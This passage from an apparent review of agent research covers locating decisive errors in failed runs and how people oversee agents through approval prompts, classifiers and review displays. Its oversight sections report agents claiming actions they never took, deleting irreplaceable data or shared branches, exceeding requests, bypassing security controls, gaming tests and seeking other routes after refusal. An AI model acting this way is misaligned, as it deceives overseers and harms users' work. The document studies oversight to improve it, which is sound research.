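### When good conduct ends in failure

Rosset and colleagues avoid counting one mistake several times. In one example, an agent had to find which member of either of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is a longer surname. The agent lost points for the choice but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, because the lookup was reasonable given what it believed. An annotator following Fan and colleagues' rule would give the lookup −1.

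Because Rosset and colleagues score conduct separately from the outcome, a good mark for conduct and a failed outcome can both be correct.

| What happened | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall or sold-out item stopped the agent, and it said so | Full credit | Failure |
| The agent got past such an obstacle and delivered the right result | Full credit | Success |
| The agent chose the wrong product or date | Loses points | Failure, if it affects the goal |
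| The agent added something the user hadn't asked for | Loses points | Failure |
| The agent stopped before a purchase it had no permission to make | Full credit | Success |

If the only suitable venue for the workshop is fully booked, for example, rejecting some of the agent's steps won't produce another one.

Rosset and colleagues intend the conduct and outcome labels to differ only when something outside the agent's control prevents success. But a run needs only 80% of the available points to pass on conduct, so an agent can pass despite one serious mistake. Some runs that passed on conduct but failed on outcome may therefore have contained a step that a rater should have rejected.

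One of the outside annotators described how easy it is to miss such a step. An agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters and sorted the results by price, so the annotator trusted the result. But the agent had picked the wrong car. A cheaper one was visible in the list, and the annotator noticed this only after reading the verifier's reasoning.

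Annotators also agreed less about whether the agent had behaved well than about whether the run succeeded. Before they saw the verifier's output, pairs of annotators had a Cohen's κ of 0.45 on behavior and 0.57 on success, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Naming the decisive mistake

Some researchers ask annotators to identify a single step instead of marking every one. A 2025 data set called Who&When contains 184 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. Its annotators looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. They judged this by reading the logs, without changing the step and running the agents again.

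At first, leading models named the annotators' step less than 10% of the time. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's score on one part of the data from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidance. They then reviewed 29 of the runs and judged the official label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the others.

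Newer methods do better. The table shows how often they name the annotators' step.

| Method | Runs generated by an algorithm | Runs from hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain that the original mistake is hard to find because a plausible but wrong instruction to a tool may lead to error messages and repeated attempts that look much worse than the instruction. Rafi and colleagues also allow for failures with more than one decisive step. They define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result, although the benchmark gives only one step per run.

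Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs and released a benchmark called Traverse. They define a mistake by three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes something, not a passive read.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It takes the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Two annotators agreed fairly well on the first mistake, with a κ of 0.73. The best of six models found it in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

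Rahman and colleagues call the first mistake the step that decides the run. They found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. But agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs that contained a first mistake, so that mistake didn't always decide the outcome. The analysis of first mistakes also leaves out runs that failed without any single decisive mistake.

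The labels are still useful. Rahman and colleagues used them to train a small model, Scout, to locate mistakes. Using Scout to pick the best of several attempts raised success on one set of computer tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. This shows that Scout can identify better runs, but it could do so without locating exactly where the worse ones failed.

### Restarting an agent inside a failed run

Shen and colleagues tested whether an agent loses its chance of success at its first mistake. They ran a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 real software problems, allowing up to 100 steps per attempt. The agent succeeded in 68% of attempts and solved 77 problems every time. The researchers studied its failures on the 21 problems it solved two to six times, because its successes showed that it could solve them.

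To estimate the agent's chance of success at points throughout a failed run, they used the following procedure:

1. They replayed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment and discarded the run if the results differed. About a quarter of the runs failed this check.
2. They restarted the agent eight times from the beginning, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. Each restarted agent had the original history up to that point and only the steps that remained.
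3. Where the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, they restarted from steps in between to narrow down the drop.
4. They raised the number of restarts to 32 on each side of the largest drop they had found.
5. They used at least 16 restarts just before and just after each step that a model judge had labelled as the first mistake.

This took 15,576 restarts across 47 failed runs. Shen and colleagues call the step where the chance of success dropped most the *decisive step*. The *point of no return* is the earliest point after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%.

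In one run, the agent had to fix incorrect spacing in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 5 it read the code for the right class, and 9 of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6 it committed to the wrong explanation, that the problem lay in a different class, and searched for that class instead. The search itself was harmless, but none of the 32 restarts after this step succeeded.

Three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated this explanation in full, and the fourth chose step 49, a test that passed. A human annotator chose step 20. All five choices came after step 6, the point of no return.

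### Where the judges pointed

Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) judged all 47 failures using the instructions from Traverse. A person with a software-engineering background judged 30 of them without knowing how the runs had ended or seeing the models' judgments.

| First mistake named | Four model judges | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 | 3 |
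| At the largest drop | 7 | 2 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 43 | 10 |
| "No mistake" | 26 | 7 |
| Total answers | 188 | 30 |

The success rate did not drop at 66% of the steps the models labelled. The researchers had suitable measurements for only ten of the human annotator's labels, and the success rate did not drop at five of those.

These figures don't prove that nothing was lost at those steps. With 16 restarts on each side, a real fall in the success rate from 50% to 40% would show up as no fall about a third of the time. After the point of no return, the success rate was also already too low to fall much further. The evidence against large losses is stronger. The measured fall was 20 percentage points or more at only 9 of the models' 162 labels, and the same number of restarts would miss a fall from 50% to 20% only about 5% of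 the time.

The labels were still better than random guesses. On average, the step a GPT-6 judge picked, together with the steps just before and after it, contained 16% of a run's total loss. The figure was 14% for the human annotator's pick and 4% for a randomly chosen step.

Shen and colleagues also included ten successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of them, GPT-5.5 in four and o3 in three. The instructions asked only for errors that contributed to a wrong outcome, so even a real mistake should not have been reported if the agent recovered from it. The human annotator reported a mistake in only one successful run. Claude Opus 5.5, which worked from the same pages as the human, reported none, but its labels were no closer to the largest drops. Reporting few or no mistakes in successful runs evidently didn't help either of them find where the failed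 runs went wrong.

The 188 answers are also less independent than they seem. The two GPT-6 models gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 runs, counting the successful ones, while GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21. A benchmark that took a majority vote of these judges would count the GPT-6 family's judgment almost twice.

### Early losses at ordinary steps

The largest drop in the agent's chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 failures, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code, so an agent could lose most of its chance while it was still exploring.

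The decisive step was usually an ordinary read, such as opening a file or searching the code. Reads made up 81% of decisive steps, but they were also 75% of all steps, so a read was only slightly more likely to be decisive than the average step. Only 6% of decisive steps were edits, compared with 31% of the steps the judges labelled. The judges tended to notice a wrong idea when the agent wrote it into the code, but by then the agent had often been working from it for a while.

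Part of this mismatch comes from the instructions. Traverse's definition of a mistake excludes passive reads, so a judge that follows it closely may not flag a decisive read. The agent's reasoning at that step can still count as a mistake, as in the Matplotlib run, but the judge would have to recognise that the explanation was wrong before the agent acted on it.

Live approval is poorly suited to catching these losses because harnesses such as Claude Code run many read-only commands without review. An approval prompt before the first edit would often come too late to prevent the largest drop, though it might still come before the point of no return.

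This seems to conflict with the customer-service experiments by Cuadron and colleagues, in which extra or missing changes were much more closely associated with failure than extra or missing lookups. But a coding agent can usually undo a bad edit if it realises its explanation of the bug was wrong, whereas a customer-service agent may not be able to restore a cancelled booking. In coding, it may therefore be more useful to question the agent's explanation before it starts editing.

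### Sudden and gradual failures

To measure how concentrated each failure was, Shen and colleagues divided the largest drop by the sum of all the drops:

concentration = largest drop / sum of all drops

They first smoothed the estimates so that the chance of success never rose during a run, because random ups and downs would otherwise have looked like extra losses. They called a failure a *cliff* if the concentration was at least 0.5 and *erosion* if it was lower. There were 17 cliffs and 30 erosions.

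In the 30 "erosion" runs, the largest drop accounted for between 20% and 49% of the total, with a median of about a third. In 26 of the 47 failures, the chance of success stayed roughly level until the largest drop. In 16 others, the agent had already lost at least 30% of its initial chance before the largest drop. The pattern is closer to the occasional large losses in DELEGATE-52 than to a steady series of small ones.

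A spread-out loss can also begin with a single mistake. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of fixing a bug until it adopts a wrong explanation. It then has three opportunities to notice the mistake, with a 30% chance of noticing at each. If it notices, its chance of fixing the bug returns to 80%. If it never notices, it fails. The table shows a run in which it misses all three opportunities.

| Event | Chance of success afterwards | Share of total loss |
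|---|---|---|
| Adopts the wrong explanation | 53% | 34% |
| Misses the first opportunity | 41% | 15% |
| Misses the second opportunity | 24% | 21% |
| Misses the third opportunity | 0% | 30% |

This counts as erosion by Shen and colleagues' measure, although correcting the first step would have restored the full 80%. Readers can't tell such a run from one with four unrelated mistakes by looking at the curve alone.

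Gradual failures (erosions) give a rater more time to step in than cliffs do. In erosions, the point of no return came a median of 13 steps after the largest drop, compared with 2 steps in cliffs. A rater who missed the moment when the agent adopted a wrong explanation could still ask a few steps later whether the evidence supported it.

### Acting on the labels

Shen and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping the agent at a given step and restarting the problem with the steps it had left. They defined the measured *restart point* as the first step where a fresh start would beat continuing by at least ten percentage points. The table shows some of the results.

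| When the agent starts again | Success on the failed runs | Success on all runs of these problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At the largest drop | 26% | 56% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| At o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% | 37% |

Acting on a judge's label made the overall result worse. But on the failed runs alone, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels did slightly better than the measured restart points. The labels were early enough to leave the agent time for another attempt, and the judge labeled a step in almost every failure. GPT-6.1 Sol's overall result was poor because it also interrupted most of the runs that would have succeeded.

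The comparison favours the measured restart points in one respect. Shen and colleagues had restart measurements only for failed runs, so they assumed that using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, an assumption they did not make for the judges. A fresh start also discards all the agent's work, so an early label can do well even if it identifies the wrong mistake. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the judges' false alarms are a practical problem than that their failure to find the exact step is one.

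The researchers also tested the restarts with 240 fresh attempts at the 30 runs that had a measured restart point. The agent succeeded 39% of the time, which was below the predicted 45% but above the estimated 26% if it had continued.

### How far to trust the decisive step

The decisive step is hard to locate. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the right step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. At the 28% rate, a judge that always named the true decisive step would match the measured one in about 53 of 188 answers. The judges matched it in 7, so imprecise measurements can't explain most of the disagreement. But the imprecision is a good reason not to rank judges by whether they name exactly the right step.

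Some of the drops reflect a shortage of steps, not a bad decision. A restart from step 80 had only 20 steps left, and 31% of all restarts ran out of steps. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the procedure for ten runs, giving each restart the full 100 steps. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six runs and moved later in the other four.

A second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results in 60 failed runs. Of the labels the researchers measured, 63% showed no drop, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step. The largest drop came a median of 27% of the way through a run. The GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in all ten of this agent's successful runs. But both agents used Qwen models and the same software, and worked on bugs in Python projects. The smaller agent ran out of steps in 58% of its restarts, so its results are weaker evidence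 about where bad decisions happen.

Value depends on the agent, so the decisive step does too. A stronger model might have looked at the wrong Matplotlib class, realised its mistake and returned to the right one. A step can also be correctly labelled as a mistake even though the measured value doesn't change there, if this agent nearly always makes that mistake.

The judges and the annotator had an advantage over a live rater because they could read everything that happened after each step. But nobody asked them how much a step had changed the agent's chance of success. The experiment shows that first-mistake labels are a poor substitute for measurements of value, but not how well a rater could estimate value if asked.

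Finally, restarts can reveal only losses that affect the test of success. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The project still passed its check, so restarts scored by that check would have shown no loss at the deletion, although an attentive rater could have prevented the deletion.

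### Repairing the suspected step

The main alternative view is that most failures have one root mistake, and that correcting it would be enough. Restarting an unchanged agent doesn't test this directly, because it measures how often the agent recovers by itself. Ma and colleagues tested repairs in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent makes plans and instructs others, such as a web-browsing agent. Their method, DoVer, has four stages:

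1. A model divides the failed run into *trials*, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out.
2. For each trial, a model suggests which step or agent went wrong and why.
3. A model rewrites the plan or an instruction to correct the suspected mistake.
4. The system keeps everything before that point, makes the correction and continues from there.

The repairs turned 18% of failed trials into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. In a different system that solved mathematical problems, the figure was 49%. When a repair worked, a change at one point was enough for the system to succeed, which is better evidence of a correctable mistake than any label based on reading the log.

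The remaining failures may still have involved such a mistake. DoVer might have picked the wrong step or written a poor correction. It can also change only plans and instructions, so it can't help a browsing agent that lacks a necessary ability, such as searching for text within a page. Ma and colleagues could confirm or rule out only 30 to 60% of the suggested explanations.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the suspected step caused the failure, either. The instruction may give the agent new information, or the agent may be luckier the second time. Shen and colleagues estimated that unchanged agents would succeed 26% of the time from the restart points, which shows how much luck can matter, although their tasks were different. To count as evidence, a repair therefore needs to succeed more often than several unchanged restarts from the same point.

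Ma and colleagues also found that any of several repairs could rescue the same task. This is evidence against a single root mistake, but it supports the idea that one well-chosen correction is often enough. The organiser of the overspent workshop could likewise have refused the $750 recording or insisted on a venue that cost $450 less. Either change would have kept the total within $5,000, so an annotator who had to name one decisive purchase would have no good reason to choose the recording over the venue.

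## People overseeing agents at work

When people approve an agent's actions one at a time, showing them the history prevents many bad approvals, but far from all. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 80 volunteers, each of whom approved or denied 12 proposed actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the approval request alone gives no reason to refuse.

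Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

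The first display is close to a single-step view, and the third is close to a full-history view. Showing volunteers the log and the restriction cut bad approvals by more than 20 percentage points, so much of the problem was missing information. But volunteers with the log still approved about a third of the forbidden actions, even though they had all the information they needed to refuse.

Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the difference from the plain log could be chance. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each display. Real users may do worse than these volunteers, who had good reason to be suspicious because they saw a forbidden action half the time.

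### A cart with two items

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people miss errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, a web agent that lists its plan and actions next to a view of the browser. People can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each participant ran three tasks at once, as someone with other work might.

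| Task | Wrong final results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant had access to both the log and the cart, and could have caught the error by comparing them.

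In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed but still didn't get the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

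Participants left some errors uncorrected for reasons other than oversight. One saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that five were probably enough. Others changed what they wanted partway through, for instance by adding dishes after seeing the menu.

### Reasonable steps as evidence for a wrong answer

In the second study, participants judged the answers from finished runs using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

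Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had been reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent searched a directory, filtered the results and chose one, all sensible steps, without showing that the agent set the wrong filter. But participants also had trouble judging an answer when they couldn't see how the agent had reached it, so hiding the process wouldn't solve the problem.

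For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the other four.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
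| Average confidence when they missed one (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they weren't meaningfully better at finding them. Going by the reported averages, they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the original display. They were also more confident with the new display when they missed an error.

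The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. The study was small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Tests that miss the defect

People can also check an agent's work carefully and still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that the provided tests didn't catch. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent.

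Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The agent's edits went straight into the file, so the experiment tested review of finished code rather than approval of each step. It still shows what people do when they have the time and tools to find a mistake.

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
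|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two defects without going through all these stages.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

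People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants seemed to become less careful after a task went well. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it is a problem for step approval, because most steps in a long run usually go well.

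### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives the figure as 93%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI warn in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that users approve commands they don't fully understand, but don't give a rate. The approval rate of about 99% that they report is for the model that reviews actions in place of the user.

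An approval rate can't show how well people review. Suppose one command in a hundred is bad. A user who rejects every bad command and 2% of the good ones approves about 97% of commands, and so does a user who approves every bad command and rejects 3% of the good ones. To tell the two users apart, we need to know which commands were bad.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers could have recognized the danger from that prompt alone, without reviewing the agent's other steps.

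The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *habituation*, in which people respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. The testers had no work of their own at risk, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier. The programmer Simon Willison finds the case against constant prompts convincing but points out that the classifier still missed 11%.

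Differences in detection rate would greatly affect an agent's chance of success over a long run. In the earlier calculation for an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong, a rater who caught nine in ten mistakes raised success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. On the same assumptions, a rater who catches 13.6% of mistakes would raise it only to 42%, and one who catches 67.5%, as Hossain's volunteers did with the full log, would raise it to 72%. Dangerous commands and forbidden transfers aren't typical mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the rough size of the effect.

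Claude Code's users approve its plans less readily than its commands, and reject 39% of the plans. They may read plans more carefully, or they may reject a plan simply to ask for changes.

### Approving less often

Approval rates also leave out steps that users never see. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was involved in 80 reports, and prompts that didn't explain what the command would do were involved in 31, with some overlap. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so even a careful user who sees only the command can't know whether it is safe.

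People may also approve an agent's actions repeatedly without trusting it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Several had seen an agent do more than they asked while staying inside the folders it was allowed to use. A permission prompt wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the agent had permission for each action.

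*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend in reviews of finished code. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 people, approval of agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Some of the increase could be justified if reviewers had learned what the agents did well. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes were faulty.

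Fewer approvals don't always mean less oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's data that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users do this more often, but according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they also interrupt the agent more. Someone who steps in when a run looks wrong may be overseeing it better than someone who routinely approves every action.

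### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for users' complaints about how agents carried out their work. They found 6,623 descriptions of failures and sorted them into 23 types. The most common complaints were that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course or agreed plan (11.5%), or reported actions it hadn't taken (10.3%). In one case of false reporting, an agent left one of 15 files unchanged but told the user it had changed that file, much like the log that listed an item that wasn't in the cart.

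The researchers then showed 73 experienced users examples of the failures and asked whether they had encountered them. Each user rated five types of failure. The table compares some of their answers with the Reddit reports.

| Failure | Share of Reddit reports | Users who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
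| Unjustified confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a test without achieving its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 types of failure, how often people reported a type on Reddit was almost uncorrelated with how many users had experienced it. Users' unprompted recall was also a poor guide to what they had experienced. Before they saw the examples, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure of this kind, and nobody mentioned flattery.

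Users were given examples to jog their memories, but they could report only the failures they had noticed. They rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, and people who hadn't experienced a failure thought it would be harder to notice than people who had. Only one person in 14 had seen an agent expose private information, which could mean that this is rare or that people seldom find out. The figures also don't show how often agents fail overall, because Mittal and colleagues left out cases where an agent couldn't solve the problem.

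### What live approval can do

The strongest reason to approve actions live is that some of them can't be undone. Anthropic describes an agent that misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of development) from a shared code repository. Reviewing the run afterwards would have explained the loss but not prevented it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar principle for its coding agent, which takes everyday low-risk actions freely but stops for review before higher-risk ones.

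Fewer prompts might also leave people more attention for the important ones, although none of these studies tested this directly. Users don't seem to object to prompts in general. In the Reddit reports, they complained 276 times that an agent took a consequential step without asking and 81 times that it asked unnecessarily.

Live approval by a person won't necessarily prevent more harm than an automatic check by a classifier. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not have caused the difference.

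A person can also tell the agent about preferences it doesn't know. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted an average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Even a highly skilled agent couldn't have known which to use without being told. Participants liked it when the agent asked about such preferences, especially if it asked all its questions at once.

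Live oversight can help against misleading websites too. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes that are already ticked when the page loads. People who could watch the agent and approve or veto its actions helped it avoid more of these designs. But overseeing the agent was mentally demanding and narrowed people's attention, and some of the designs still succeeded.

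### When to ask

Checking partway through a run can save time, as Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, showed with a model and an experiment. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance that its first error comes at step m is

pᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − p)

In the shopping task, the agent took eight steps, with 87.5% accuracy and 20 seconds per step. The first error comes in the first four steps 41% of the time and in the last four 24% of the time. If it comes at step 2, a user who checks after step 4 has the agent redo three steps, which takes 60 seconds, instead of the seven steps and 140 seconds needed if the user checks only at the end. If the first error comes at step 8, the check after step 4 was wasted. The model is used to calculate when the agent should ask for a check, based on how likely each case is and how long people need to check the work and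 find the error.

The researchers tried this schedule on 48 people, who had to find and correct errors planted in shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks. Compared with checking only at the end, it cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. Thirty-nine participants preferred the schedule.

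In the model, users recognise an error whenever they check, but people in the other studies often missed errors when they checked. The model also accounts only for time, so an agent about to pay for a non-refundable venue should stop for approval even if the schedule doesn't call for a check. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, one of eight participants said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

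### Do approvals lead to success?

No published study appears to follow people's approvals of individual steps through to the outcome and measure whether the approved steps made success more likely. Existing experiments each cover part of the question. Hossain and colleagues knew in advance which actions were forbidden, but their volunteers judged prepared scenarios, so no decision affected whether a task succeeded. Zhou and colleagues measured how long it took to finish a task with planted errors. The testers hired by Anthropic saw a single dangerous command that never ran.

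He et al. came closest by comparing outcomes with and without approval of each action, and they found almost no difference on average. Taking part in planning or execution also demanded more mental effort and didn't help people judge when to trust the result. But a comparison between groups can't show which approvals mattered or whether people rejected the right steps.

Other evidence on working with agents is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. In most of the systems that did well, people could change the plan, answer questions or take over the browser, rather than only approve or reject a step.

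To measure the effect of approval itself, researchers could record what people decide at each step and use restarts to see whether those people tend to reject the steps that lower the chance of success. The researchers would also have to let the agent continue after each rejection, because it may soon propose a different version of the same mistake. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when a user refuses permission.
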